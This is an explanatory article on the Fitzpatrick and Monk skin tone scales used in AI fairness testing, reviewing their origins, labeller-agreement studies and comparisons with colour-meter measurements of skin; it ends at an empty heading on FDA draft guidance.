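# Skin tone scales in AI fairness testing: the Fitzpatrick scale, the Monk Skin Tone Scale and Casual Conversations

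## The two scales and how they came into AI testing

A skin tone scale is an ordered list of categories for sorting people by how light or dark their skin is. Testers of AI systems use these scales because cameras, face detectors and pulse sensors have often worked worse for people with darker skin. They sort people by skin tone, run the system on each group and compare the error rates. Most of this work uses one of two scales. The Fitzpatrick scale, from dermatology, has six types defined by how skin burns and tans in the sun. The Monk Skin Tone Scale (the Monk scale, or MST), which Google released in 2022, has ten colour samples, from lightest (1) to darkest (10).

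An error rate "for darker skin" depends on who counts as darker. Suppose a face detector misses 2% of people with medium brown skin and 10% of people with very dark skin. A tester who puts both in one "darker" group and recruits fifty of each will get an error rate of 6%. With ninety medium brown people and ten very dark ones, the rate is 2.8%. In Google's *A closer look at the research*, Google product manager Xango Eyeé similarly says that a fairness test cannot show how well a model works for people with darker skin if the scale leaves most of them out.

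### The Fitzpatrick scale

Thomas Fitzpatrick, a dermatologist at Harvard, devised his scale in 1975 to help set doses for a psoriasis treatment. Patients swallowed methoxsalen, a drug that makes skin sensitive to light, and then sat under ultraviolet lamps. Doctors had been using hair and eye colour to guess how much ultraviolet light a white patient could tolerate. Fitzpatrick (1988) described phototoxic reactions in patients who took 0.6 mg of the drug per kilogram of body weight and two hours later received 4 to 6 joules of ultraviolet per square centimetre, and he wrote that these first doses were "obviously too high".

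Fitzpatrick instead asked patients how their skin reacted to the sun. According to the review *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity*, they graded how red their skin was 24 hours after their first unprotected exposure of the summer, and how tanned it was after seven days. He used their answers to sort them into four types, I to IV. The scheme included only white people, and another review, *Melanometry for objective evaluation of skin pigmentation in pulse oximetry studies*, reports that the original questions took no account of skin colour.

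The wording of the Fitzpatrick types varies between versions. In one common version, type I "always burns, never tans", type IV "rarely burns, tans with ease" and type VI "never burns, tans very easily". Ellis Monk, the sociologist who developed the rival Monk Skin Tone Scale, reproduces this version in *Skin Tone and Medical Devices*, his slides for the US Food and Drug Administration.

Types V and VI were added about a decade after the first four, type V for brown skin of Asian and Latin American origin and type VI for dark skin of African origin. The scale therefore mixes reaction to the sun, the basis of the first four types, with pigment or ancestry, the main basis of the last two. This causes trouble even in the clinic. Susan Taylor, a dermatologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Reuters that people who look at her would assume she is type V, which rarely or never burns, but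 that she does burn (Dave, 2021, *Google searches for new measure of skin tones to curb bias*).

### From the clinic to the photograph

Technology companies adopted the Fitzpatrick scale largely because it was already available. Unicode, the body that oversees emoji, based five emoji skin tones on it in 2014 and described it as "without negative associations". In 2018 Gender Shades, a study of commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a face, made the scale popular for evaluating AI, though it called the scale a "starting point". Scientists who later ran similar studies told Dave that they kept using it to stay consistent with earlier work. That was reasonable for each of them, but it is a poor way for a field to choose a scale.

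Fitzpatrick types are assigned differently in AI testing than in medicine. A doctor asks how a patient's skin burns and tans. A computer vision team has labellers look at photographs of faces and assign each one a type from I to VI, without asking the people pictured about burning or tanning. The result is an image-labelled Fitzpatrick type. The face recognition company AnyVision, for instance, gave its labellers celebrities as reference points: Derek Jeter for type IV, Tyra Banks for V and 50 Cent for VI.

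Researchers at the US Department of Homeland Security and its biometric test facility objected to this in October 2020. In slides that Monk reprints in his own, they pointed out that all computer vision work with the scale up to then had relied on people judging pigmentation from images. They wrote that such ratings "likely do not reflect FST" (Fitzpatrick skin type). They added that even a properly assessed type is an unreliable guide to skin colour, and recommended that evaluators of face recognition stop using the scale.

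The six types also divide people unevenly, with four for white skin, one for brown and one for black. In the 2021 paper that released the first Casual Conversations dataset, which has videos of 3,000 people with skin types labelled from images, Facebook's researchers acknowledged that the scale "clearly does not encompass the diversity within brown and black skin tones". A product could work for golden brown skin and fail for much deeper tones, and with so few categories an average can hide the failures, as in the detector example above.

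Tests on the Fitzpatrick scale are still useful when they find a large gap, even though the scale's groups are coarse. Deborah Raji, who audits AI systems, defended the scale to Dave as a first measure that helps to "identify red flags". Results that show no gap are less trustworthy. In 2021 Google said, based on tests on the six types, that its phone-camera pulse readings erred by 1.8% on average whether users had light or dark skin. That figure doesn't show how large the error is for users at the darkest end of type VI.

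The Fitzpatrick scale is still in use. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of image generators, describes it as widely repurposed for AI evaluation, despite its well-documented problems with darker skin.

### How Monk made his scale

Monk is a professor at Harvard who studies colourism, which is discrimination by skin tone, both within and between racial groups. In his essay *The Unceasing Significance of Colorism* (2021), he argues that the usual comparison of Black and white Americans hides a long-standing stratification by skin tone. For adults aged 25 to 44, his slides give a schooling gap of 10.2 months between Black and white Americans in one national survey, and 15.4 months between light- and dark-skinned people in another, the National Survey of American Life. He therefore warns that race and skin tone "are NOT the same characteristic" (his capitals). Treating a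 Monk tone as a race, or inferring a tone from a census category, loses the distinction he built the scale to capture.

Monk started on the scale in 2019, when his wife was pregnant and they wondered what skin tone their child would have. She pushed him to make a scale, he told The Harvard Gazette in *Teaching algorithms about skin tones* (2022). He settled on ten tones because people stop labelling consistently when there are more. Ten is "pretty much the breaking point", he says in a later Harvard profile by Simon, *Lives saved by sociologist's fix for skin tone bias*.

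It is less clear how Monk chose these ten colours. Reuters' *Google unveils new 10-shade skin tone scale to test AI for bias* says he curated them with Photoshop and other digital art tools. His slides list fieldwork in the United States and Brazil, software that generates faces for psychology experiments, and world maps of ultraviolet exposure and skin tone. Google's *Working together to build AI for everyone* adds consultations with social psychologists and feedback from members of overlooked communities. But *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2024) states that the method behind the palette "is not publicly known". The abstract of Monk's own paper, *The Monk Skin Tone Scale* (2023), calls the scale validated and names Google and Meta as adopters, but does not describe how he chose the tones.

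These accounts are compatible. Monk and Google have named the ingredients and the tools, but none of these accounts gives a rule that leads from the fieldwork to ten specific colours, so an outsider cannot derive the palette again and check it. It has to earn trust through tests of how people use it and how it compares with real skin. (Cook and colleagues, it should be said, propose a competing scale of their own, and four of them worked on the 2020 Homeland Security slides.)

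### Google's adoption

Google's Responsible AI team first contacted Monk a few years before the launch. Their joint work later turned to finding an alternative to the Fitzpatrick scale, on which Google had largely relied for its photo AI, and the team then learned that Monk had made his own scale. In June 2021, Google told Reuters that it was working on "more inclusive" measures but declined to give details. The scale launched publicly on 11 May 2022, when *Improving skin tone representation across Google* (Doshi, 2022) announced the partnership with Monk. Simon dates Google's adoption of the scale to 2020, but that date can refer at most to internal work.

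The Google announcement set out several uses:

- evaluating and improving the models that detect faces in images
- a filter by skin tone for makeup searches in Google Images, such as "bridal makeup looks"
- a wider range of skin tones in the results of broad searches about people
- evaluating a new set of photo filters in Google Photos
- a standard way for websites to label their images by skin tone, hair colour and hair texture

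Only the first and fourth of these are tests. In the others, the scale is part of the product, so a wrong label changes what a user sees.

Google released the scale for anyone to use in research or products. *How the Monk Scale Can Transform Dermatology and Skin Tone Matching*, in Cosmetics & Toiletries, gives the licence as Creative Commons Attribution 4.0, which lets other companies copy and adapt the palette if they credit Monk. Google also cited a survey in which Americans felt better represented by the Monk scale than by the Fitzpatrick scale. Doshi, then head of product for responsible AI, told Reuters that problems could still arise if a company has too little data on some of the tones, or if lighting and personal perception bias the people or tools that classify skin tone.

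In October 2025, a Google page still presented the Monk scale as a tool for evaluating datasets and models, and offered example images that Monk had labelled himself. It did not list the products Google tests this way or give any error rates by tone. Google said in its online store in 2025 that it was using the ten shades. In a vaguer store passage from 2026, it says its Pixel phones have "a colour scale" that captures the full range of skin tones, but does not name Monk in that sentence. Monk made the strongest statement, telling the Associated Press (*Tech Industry Tried Reducing AI Bias*, 2025) that the scale was already built into dozens of products at Google and elsewhere, including camera phones, video games and image generators. He was less sure about funding for future work of this kind, given the political mood in Washington. These sources are decent evidence that Google kept the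 scale, but they contain very little about what its tests found.

### Measured colour and apparent tone

AI testers apply both scales by eye. The alternative is a colour meter, a calibrated device held against the skin that measures its colour under its own fixed light. Cook and colleagues used one that images a patch of 7 square millimetres, and took readings on both hands and both cheekbones of each volunteer. They expressed the results in CIELAB, a colour system with three coordinates. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, a* increases with redness, and b* increases with yellowness.

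The hue angle combines the last two:

hue angle = arctan(b* / a*)

Skin's hue angle runs from pinkish at low values to yellowish at high ones, whatever the lightness. In the first of the two studies by Cook and colleagues, the volunteers ranged from about 20° to 65°. Two people with the same L* of 55 can look quite different, one rosy and one golden, and a scale that runs only from light to dark can't record that difference.

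Dermatologists often use a third number, the individual typology angle (ITA), which combines lightness with yellowness:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*), in degrees

Lower angles mean darker skin. The usual cut-offs of 55°, 41°, 28°, 10° and −30° separate six classes: very light, light, intermediate, tan, brown and dark. For skin with an L* of 60 and a b* of 15, the fraction is 10/15, or 0.67, and the angle is about 34°, which is intermediate. For skin with an L* of 35 and a b* of 12, the fraction is −15/12, or −1.25, and the angle is about −51°, which is well within the dark class.

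If the first person's b* rises from 15 to 20 and the lightness stays the same, the angle drops to about 27°, and the formula classifies that person as "tan" even though their skin is no darker. Cook and colleagues object that ITA ignores redness and that nobody has given a theoretical reason for the fixed 50 in the formula.

The Monk tones are unevenly spaced in lightness. The colour codes printed on the card in Monk's slides convert to L* values of roughly 94, 92 and 93 for the first three tones, which differ more in yellowness than in lightness. The fifth tone is near 78, the sixth near 55 and the tenth near 15. The drop between the fifth and sixth is the widest on the scale, so a person whose skin falls in that gap has no close match. Google did not aim for even steps, explaining that equally spaced colours would have been the simplest choice but would have ignored how colourism has affected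 different communities.

A colour meter measures the colour of the skin itself, whereas a labeller judges apparent skin tone from an image, which is affected by the light, the camera and the exposure. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), which introduces a large set of photographs labelled on the Monk scale, warns that a person of tone 10 may look like tone 3 under intense light. The camera alone can make a large difference. When Cook and colleagues compared photographs of the same eight people, taken on the same day with different devices, the faces from one camera were on average 21.7 L* units darker than those from another. Light, camera and exposure also affect the L* and ITA values that software computes from a photograph's pixels.

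A tester also cannot turn a Monk label into a measurement by looking up the colour of the sample. *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026) points out that the reference colours are perceptual and that Monk defined them under uncalibrated lighting. Monk wants researchers to collect both apparent tone and measurements of the skin. Measurements matter more for a pulse sensor, which shines light into the skin, while apparent tone matters more for a face detector, which receives only the picture. But if the detector fails on a dark picture, the tester cannot tell from apparent tone alone whether the skin or the room was dark.

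## Surveys and labelling experiments: do people accept the scales and agree on the labels?

To test the Monk scale, Google and Monk asked people whether they felt represented on it and had labellers apply it to photographs.

### Felt representation

Heldreth, Monk and colleagues (2024), in *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?*, surveyed 2,214 people in the United States about the Fitzpatrick scale, the Monk scale and the 40-shade palette of the cosmetics brand Fenty Beauty. Respondents found the Fitzpatrick scale less inclusive than the other two, especially if they had darker skin, were people of colour or were women. There was no statistically significant difference between the Monk scale and the Fenty palette in how well represented people felt.

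The paper's abstract gives no ratings, so it doesn't show how much lower the Fitzpatrick scale scored. In a sample of this size, even a modest gap can be statistically significant. Xango Eyeé of Google, a co-author, said respondents felt that the Monk scale was "just as inclusive" as the larger beauty palettes. The study found no difference between Monk and Fenty, which makes a large difference unlikely but doesn't show that the two are equal.

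The figure to cite is 2,214 respondents, although in May 2022 Reuters reported around 3,000 and Google wrote of "thousands of adults". Both described a comparison with larger palettes, so they probably meant the same survey. The researchers may have dropped incomplete answers before publication, but this is a guess.

The Fitzpatrick scale may have done badly because, as Monk argues in his slides, its colours sit in a narrow middle range, too dark for many light-skinned people and not dark enough for many dark-skinned ones. Fenty's thirty extra shades brought no measurable gain over a ten-tone scale with a wide range, which fits that explanation.

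Heldreth, a social psychologist at Google, said the team was looking for "that subjective moment where people can see their skin tone on the scale". That is close to the right test for a makeup filter, where users pick their own tone, but in a fairness test strangers pick the tone from a photograph. A woman who readily places herself at tone 7 may still get a 5 from one labeller and an 8 from another, and a survey about feeling represented can't measure that disagreement. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* cites the survey only for how people perceive the scales, which is all the survey's evidence can support.

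### The MST-E experiments

Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, tested how people label skin tone. They first built MST-E (Monk Skin Tone Examples), a set of 1,515 images and 31 videos of 19 people. One to three people represent each Monk tone, with only one each for tones 7 and 10. The team collected all the pictures of each person within four hours so that the person's skin would not change, but varied the light, pose and facial expression.

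Monk supplied the reference labels. For each person he chose the photograph that best showed their skin tone and approved a single tone for it. The researchers then picked a matching photograph of the same person in worse light.

The first labellers were ten professional photographers, five in India and five in the United States. The team had considered dermatologists, but in a pilot the dermatologists tended to guess at skin hidden under clothing, as they might in a clinic. The photographers labelled the portraits Monk had chosen, mixed in with 31 other pictures, and did the same with the badly lit ones about a week later. The median label from the photographers in India was within one tone of Monk's for 88.9% of images, compared with 83.4% for those in the United States.

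The larger experiment used paid labellers in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana. They were trained in the Monk scale but had no other expertise. Each image received five labels from each country, 25 in all, and the researchers mixed the images into a much larger set so that labellers would not remember a face and repeat their earlier answer. The labellers also labelled 86,809 faces in 41,471 photographs from Open Images, a large public collection whose pictures vary greatly in quality. Google spent about $780,000 on the labels, at estimated wages from $6 an hour in India to $19 in Hungary.

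Schumann and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in labels that comes from real differences between the people pictured:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance among labels for the same person)

An ICC of 1 means labellers always give the same person the same tone, while an ICC near 0 means labels for one person vary about as much as labels for different people.

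| What the labellers saw | ICC within each country |
|---|---|
| All images of each of the 19 people | 0.86 to 0.94 |
| Monk's chosen portraits | 0.90 to 0.96 |
| The same people in worse light | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| Faces from Open Images | 0.875 to 0.91 |

These values are high, but an ICC also depends on who is in the pictures. Monk's labels for the 19 people cover the whole scale and have a variance of about 8. If the labels for each person scatter around their average with a standard deviation of one tone (a variance of 1), the ICC is 8/9, or 0.89. So labellers can have an ICC in the reported range and still often differ by a tone. If the same labellers, with the same scatter, labelled a group split evenly between tones 4, 5 and 6, where the variance is only 0.67, their ICC would fall to 0.40. This lower figure is more relevant to comparisons between medium brown skin and slightly darker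 skin.

Agreement did not differ significantly between Open Images and MST-E, so it doesn't seem to depend on carefully staged portraits. But Open Images has no reference labels from Monk, and its faces are mostly light-skinned.

With all five countries pooled, the paid labellers' median label was within one tone of Monk's for 18 of the 19 people, or 94.7%. The one-tone tolerance comes from earlier work on the Fitzpatrick scale. In one such study, on a dermatology dataset, between 71% and 85% of crowd labels were within one type of a dermatologist's. The difference isn't evidence that the Monk scale is easier to use, because the pictures, labellers and experts were all different. A one-step tolerance is stricter on the Monk scale, though, because it has ten tones and the Fitzpatrick scale has six types. If labels and guesses were spread evenly, random guesses would land within one step 28%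 of the time on the Monk scale and 44% of the time on the Fitzpatrick scale.

Allowing an error of one tone is still lenient for a fairness test. A labeller who gives a tone 6 person a 5 counts as correct, even though the scale's widest gap in lightness lies between those two tones. If the tester divides "lighter" from "darker" there, that label puts the person in the wrong group. The medians also differed from Monk's labels by an average of 0.78 tones, in good light and bad. The results per person suggest that nearly all the medians were within one tone, which would mean that most were one tone off and a minority were exact.

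An earlier version of the paper used an unnamed expert as the reference, and the reviewers who rejected it asked what qualified this person to set the ground truth for something the paper called subjective. The published version names Monk as the expert and gives his credentials. A match with his labels shows that people can learn to use the scale as its inventor does, which is useful for consistency. It doesn't show that the labels match the skin, and the data card for MST-E lists no colour meter readings of the 19 people.

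Software did badly on these images, though it would be much cheaper than labellers. Schumann and colleagues averaged the skin pixels in each image and looked up the nearest Monk colour. Their skin detector picked up bits of background and missed parts of faces, particularly dark ones. The results were still inaccurate when the researchers cropped the skin by hand.

### Differences between countries

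High agreement within a country can hide a difference between countries. If every labeller in one country chose one tone lighter than every labeller in another, the ICC within each country would stay the same. Schumann and colleagues therefore tested whether labels varied with the labeller's country, and found that they did on both MST-E and Open Images. The test statistics don't measure how many tones apart the countries were, and with 86,809 faces even a tiny shift would be statistically significant.

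Monk gave one person in MST-E a 6, for example, while the photographers in India tended to choose tones from 3 to 5 for this person and those in the United States chose tones from 5 to 7. This is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers compared the two groups on 36 images and found three significant differences, when chance alone would produce about two. They call the finding suggestive, which seems right, and rely on the larger experiment for the stronger claim.

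To work out how many labellers an image needs, Schumann and colleagues used the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of an average of k labels from the reliability r of a single one:

reliability of k labels = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With an r of 0.82, the lowest value in the table, three labels give a reliability of 0.93 and ten give 0.98. On these numbers alone, the seven extra labellers would hardly be worth the money. But the formula treats disagreements as random noise that averages out, so it doesn't account for a bias shared by a whole country. Three labellers from one country would score as very reliable, even though their average would keep that country's bias in full.

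Schumann and colleagues recommend at least two labellers from each of at least five regions, ten in total, when pictures are difficult or of unknown quality. For good pictures, one per region is probably enough. Three labellers per image was the usual practice, so ten would more than triple the cost. A tester who can't afford that would do better to keep the five regions and use fewer labellers in each. They also suggest hiring labellers from the region where a product will be used, but say that this needs more study.

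### A more independent test

Google staff and Monk wrote both of these favourable studies, with one other outside author, Alan Clark of The Value Engineers, on the survey. Heldreth, Monk and Susanna Ricco of Google are authors of both, and Monk was a visiting researcher at Google when he worked on the second. These ties are a reason to examine closely the choices behind the numbers, above all the use of Monk's own labels as the standard, though not a reason to think the numbers are wrong. Outsiders can check some of the numbers, because Google released MST-E publicly (as Google Research's *Consensus and subjectivity of skin tone annotation for ML fairness* (2023) announced) together with the crowd's labels.

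Barrett and colleagues (2023), in *Skin Deep*, had less at stake, although they thank Google's Monk scale team for early resources. They first reviewed 50 computer vision papers that had labelled skin tone. Only nine described the procedure in detail, analysed the uncertainty in the labels and reported how many people had each skin tone. Of the other 41 papers, 34 did not analyse uncertainty, ten did not describe the procedure, eight did not name the scale and seven did not make clear who the labellers were. Four of the 50 used racial terms, such as "Asian-skin", as skin tone categories.

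Barrett and colleagues recruited 165 people in the United States and varied three things: the colours (Fitzpatrick or Monk), their order (light to dark or dark to light) and the pictures (portraits, or medical images of skin conditions without a whole face). That made eight set-ups, with about twenty people in each. Participants marked a lower and an upper limit on a continuous line, with the scale's colours underneath as a guide, rather than choosing a category. The width of the range shows how unsure one labeller was, and the scatter of the limits shows how much labellers disagreed with each other.

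Only the type of picture affected agreement. Labellers agreed more on portraits than on the skin images (p = 0.0015 for the lower limit and 0.0029 for the upper). A face provides more context, but it also indicates the person's likely race, and labellers who rely on that can agree with one another and all be wrong. High agreement on faces, which Schumann and colleagues also found, is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

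Individual labellers tended to mark narrower ranges, indicating less uncertainty, when the scale ran from dark to light (p = 0.029), except when they used the Fitzpatrick colours on skin images. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar order may have made people think harder. They also note that their tool asked for the lower limit first, which may have interacted with the order. Google's labellers picked a single tone, so it's unclear whether the effect would appear in ordinary labelling.

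The choice between Fitzpatrick and Monk colours had no significant effect on agreement. Ratings on the two scales also correlated fairly well, with R² values (the share of variation in one that the other accounts for) between 0.66 and 0.72. This result is compatible with the claim in Monk's slides that his scale is as easy to use as the Fitzpatrick scale, but it isn't strong support. People marked a continuous line instead of choosing from six or ten categories, and a longer scale would be expected to cause more disagreement when people have to choose a category. For portraits, the scale did affect how wide a range people marked (p = 0.024).

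Barrett and colleagues also checked whether labellers shift other people's tones towards their own. They found a faint trend in that direction that was not significant (R² of 0.10 at most). But 78% of their labellers were white and few placed themselves at the dark end of the scale, so the experiment had little chance of detecting such a bias among darker-skinned labellers. Schumann and colleagues recorded only their labellers' region. Neither study shows whether people with very dark skin would separate tones 8, 9 and 10 differently from everyone else.

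## Comparisons with measured skin colour: do the labels match the skin?

Labellers can agree on a person's skin tone and still be wrong. To check a label, researchers have to hold a colour meter against the person's skin and compare the reading with the label. Two of the main studies of this kind come from the Maryland Test Facility and its partners, who test face recognition for the US Department of Homeland Security.

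### Self-reported Fitzpatrick types

In *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) studied 345 volunteers, 181 Black and 164 White, who came for a test of face cameras in May 2019. Staff took a colour meter reading on each cheekbone and averaged the two L* (lightness) values. The volunteers chose their own Fitzpatrick type on a paper form. The option for type VI included the words "deeply pigmented", which should have helped the types track skin colour.

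The Fitzpatrick types that volunteers chose tracked their measured skin lightness only moderately. Type alone explained 48% of the variance in lightness, while race alone explained 72%. Adding type to race raised that by five percentage points, to 77%. The rank correlation between type and lightness was 0.51 across all the volunteers but only 0.23 within each racial group. Most of the overall correlation arose because Black volunteers most often chose type VI and White volunteers most often chose type III.

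Race explained so much partly because the sample contained only two groups, whose skin barely overlapped in lightness. A single cut-off on L* would have sorted about 90% of the volunteers correctly by race. Race would probably have explained less if the sample had included Asian and Hispanic volunteers, so the 72% does not justify using race as a measure of skin tone. The weak correlation within each group is stronger evidence against the Fitzpatrick scale, although correlations tend to shrink when the people compared are more alike.

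### One person, many photographs

Howard and colleagues also computed lightness (L*) from the pixels of the volunteers' faces in photographs. L* differed between a person's darkest and lightest photographs by an average of 38 units for Black volunteers and 39 for White volunteers, three times the 13-unit gap between the two groups' averages. All the photographs came from the same facility with standard office lighting, and the cameras accounted for much of the variation.

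The range from darkest to lightest exaggerates the problem a little, because each person had about 18 photographs and the extremes of 18 lie much further apart than two typical pictures. If the values for a person's photographs follow a bell curve, a range of 38 units means that two photographs picked at random differ by about 12, which is still almost as much as the gap between the groups.

The lightness of these photographs correlated at only 0.45 with the colour meter readings. The correlation rose to 0.78 when the researchers adjusted for the camera and used only photographs from a single day. It reached 0.92 with one webcam, a plain grey background and a correction for how light that background looked. A photograph taken this way can therefore stand in for a colour meter, but a tester can't apply the background correction to pictures collected from the web.

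To find out what poor measurements do to a fairness test, the researchers ran a simulation. They invented a face recognition score for each volunteer:

score = 0.8 + 0.01 × gender + 0.01 × age + 0.01 × lightness + random noise

Lightness was the colour meter reading. Age and lightness were standardised, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.03. Race was not in the formula. The researchers then acted as a tester who doesn't know the formula and has to work out which characteristics affect the score. They fitted models that could include gender, age, lightness and race, and kept the one with the best Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises each extra variable. They did this for 1,000 random resamples of the volunteers.

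| Source of the lightness values | Models that kept lightness | Models that kept race |
|---|---|---|
| Colour meter | 97.2% | 16.5% |
| Poorly controlled photographs | 29.2% | 99.6% |

The 16.5% is expected, because AIC keeps a useless variable about 16% of the time. But with the photographs, nearly every selected model included race, which had no effect on the scores. The estimated effect of lightness also fell from the true 0.01 to 0.003. Race predicted a person's real lightness better than the noisy photographs did, so race substituted for lightness in the models. A tester with these results would report a racial gap and conclude that skin tone hardly mattered.

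The simulation shows how this mistake can happen. It isn't evidence that the racial gaps in published audits are mistakes, since a real system can fail for reasons other than skin tone that are linked to race.

Howard and colleagues did not directly test Fitzpatrick labels assigned from photographs, because nobody in the study assigned any. They inferred that such labels would be unreliable because the pixel values vary so much, but that inference needed a test with human labellers.

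### Monk labels against the colour meter

Cook and colleagues, who include all four authors of the 2021 paper, ran that test, though with the Monk scale instead of the Fitzpatrick one. They measured errors as a colour distance, ΔE, which is the straight-line distance between two colours in CIELAB:

ΔE = √((difference in L*)² + (difference in a*)² + (difference in b*)²)

Two colours that differ by 6 in lightness, 2 in redness and 3 in yellowness are √(36 + 4 + 9) = 7 apart. The left and right sides of a volunteer's face differed by 3.5 on average, which the researchers took as the smallest error to expect from a human rater.

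They also built an alternative, the Colorimetric Skin Tone scale, from 2,517 colour meter readings of faces. They chose ten evenly spaced lightness (L*) values between 20 and 70, then used the readings to predict the hue and colour strength of skin at each value.

In the first study, 1,747 volunteers rated their own skin on all three scales. The researchers compared each colour on the Monk scale and on their own new scale with the average measured hand colour of the people who chose it. On a white background, eight of the ten colours on the new scale had an error below 15, compared with three on the Monk scale. Monk tones 1 to 5 matched less closely than the corresponding colours on the new scale. These five tones, half of the Monk scale, are lighter than the skin of anyone in the study, with lightness (L*) values of about 78 or more, compared with about 30 to 70 for the volunteers.

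The new scale had an advantage because the same laboratory had built it from readings by the same kind of meter. The researchers needed exact colour values, so they used Monk's flat swatches instead of the shaded circles meant for labelling. A poor colour match does limited harm in a fairness test, because if light-skinned people choose tone 3 and darker people choose tone 6, the tester can still put them in the right order.

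Cook and colleagues fitted models that predicted people's ratings on each scale from measured skin colour and race. For the Monk scale and their own colour scale, the models also included the screen background and test site. The adjusted R² was 0.30 for the Fitzpatrick scale, 0.57 for the Monk scale and 0.61 for their own. (The 0.30 isn't comparable with the earlier 48% for Fitzpatrick types, which came from predicting lightness from type in a sample with only two racial groups.) Unsurprisingly, both colour scales did clearly better than the Fitzpatrick scale, which relies on a question about sunburn, and the difference between the two was small.

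The new scale is finer, though. With everything else equal, the volunteers' full range of lightness spanned fewer than three steps on the Fitzpatrick scale, about five on the Monk scale and about eight on the new one. Ratings on the new scale also shifted more when the screen background changed from grey to white, moving 1.1 steps towards the light end, compared with 0.7 steps on the Monk scale.

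### The same lightness, a different label

In the second study, 1,523 people rated photographs of eight others, using either the Monk scale or the new scale. Three cameras photographed each face, and each rater saw one picture of each person. Two of the cameras differed by about 23 L* units in how light they made the faces look, but the ratings differed by the equivalent of only 5 or 6. The raters discounted about three quarters of the difference, so the 2021 paper underestimated how well people can judge skin tone from a badly exposed picture.

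The result for race was much worse. At the same measured lightness, raters placed White people about 2.1 Monk tones lighter than Black people, equivalent to 17.6 L* units, or more than 40% of the measured range of skin lightness. The lightness of the faces in the photographs didn't explain the difference. It appeared among Asian, Black, Hispanic and White raters, and remained even with about 250 raters per image on each scale.

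Hiring labellers in several regions, as Google's researchers advise, won't remove this bias if people everywhere share it.

The figure of 2.1 tones is unreliable, however, because the model estimated the effects of five characteristics (lightness, hue, colour strength, race and gender) from only eight faces, four Black and four White. With so few faces, a model can fit the data well even when its estimates are wrong. The 1,523 raters provide strong evidence of how people saw these eight faces, but little evidence of how they would see others. The direction of the bias is more certain, because it appeared in two pairs of Black and White people with similar measured lightness and also in the first study, where White volunteers rated their own skin about 1.2 Monk tones lighter than Black volunteers with the same measured lightness did.

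### Perception or reflectance?

A defender of the Monk scale can reply that its labels are meant to capture how other people see someone, not how much light their skin reflects. If people see a Black man as darker than a White man with the same meter reading, they may also treat him as darker, and sociologists who study colourism need to record that. Monk argues in his slides that "subjective" and "objective" measures may detect different mechanisms. Gaps in pulse oximeters' estimates of blood oxygen, for example, could be linked to social determinants of health as well as to pigment.

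This is a good defence of the scale in sociology, but a weaker one in AI testing. A camera records the light from a face, which doesn't depend on how labellers perceive the person. If a face detector fails because dark skin reflects too little light, the tester needs to know how much light the skin reflects. Perceived tone is more relevant to a model trained on human judgements, such as ratings of attractiveness, because the model could learn the raters' biases.

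The reply also conflicts with one of Monk's own aims, which is to keep skin tone separate from race, because a label that shifts by two tones with the person's race mixes the two. Suppose a face recognition system fails more often for Black people because its training data contained too few of them, and skin tone has no effect. If labellers saw Black faces as darker, their labels would make the failures look like a skin tone problem. Labels meant to record social perception also shouldn't shift by most of a tone when the screen background changes.

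Measurements are also imperfect because they depend on where the meter touches the skin. In a study of 789 people, 13.6% counted as dark when staff measured the forehead, but only 5.1% when they measured the inner upper arm, which gets less sun. A tester who prefers measurements still has to choose a site, which should be the face when testing a face detector.

### How many people count as dark?

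*Comparison of methods for characterizing skin pigment diversity in research cohorts* (Lipnick, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 637 intensive care patients and 152 healthy volunteers in San Francisco. Monk is one of its authors, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) helped fund it. Staff compared participants' skin with printed colour charts in person, so cameras could not affect the labels. The Fitzpatrick scale has no standard colour chart, so they used a six-colour version from the internet.

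| Definition of "dark" | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Perceived Fitzpatrick type V or VI | 26% |
| Self-identified as Black or African American | 23% |
| Monk tone 8, 9 or 10 | 16% |
| Perceived Fitzpatrick type VI only | 16% |
| ITA below −30° | 14% |
| ITA below −50° | 7% |

A study that follows the usual practice of counting Fitzpatrick types V and VI as dark could report almost twice as many dark-skinned participants as it would using the colour meter. The Monk figure is much closer to the measured one. The comparison is a little rough, because staff did not use every method on every person. Much of the difference between the scales also comes from the grouping, since the Fitzpatrick figure falls to 16% when only type VI counts as dark.

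The Monk labels were also better for identifying dark-skinned people. Of the people with Monk tones 8 to 10, 77% had an ITA below −30°, compared with 51% of those with perceived type V or VI. ITA values for people with perceived type VI ranged from −76° to 21°, from very dark skin to the class dermatologists call tan.

The Monk categories overlapped as well, especially at the light end. The middle half of people with tone 2 had ITA values from 39° to 49°, and the middle half with tone 3 from 36° to 48°. Lipnick and colleagues calculated a colour distance of 3.0 between tones 1 and 2, less than the average of 3.5 that Cook and colleagues found between the two sides of the same face, so no labeller can be expected to separate those two tones reliably. The division between tones 7 and 8 was much clearer. The middle half of people had values from −23° to −6° for tone 7 and from −55° to −29° for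 tone 8.

Lipnick and colleagues also criticise the standard ITA classes. Earlier researchers set the cut-offs from sun-protected skin on the backs of mostly light-skinned volunteers, and the "dark" class has no lower limit. About half of the people in it had an ITA below −50°, and the researchers propose a separate "very dark" class for them. They did not test whether the staff's biases affected the labels, and they advise against relying on any visual scale alone. They recommend measuring the skin and also using a scale such as Monk's, partly to catch errors in the measurements. In their own study, some people's ITA changed between visits while their Monk tone didn't, which led the team to discover a wrong setting on the meter.

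A 2026 poster from Rotterdam, *Raising the standard for skin tone labels* by Diamantidis, Ingvar and colleagues, supports much of this. It compared both scales with ITA on the forearms of 517 adults at dermatology clinics. Monk labels correlated more strongly with measured pigmentation than Fitzpatrick types did, particularly when people rated themselves. But the average standard deviation of ITA within a category was only slightly smaller for the Monk scale (11.8°) than for the Fitzpatrick scale (13.7°), even though the Monk scale has four more categories, which should make each one narrower.

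### The FDA's draft guidance

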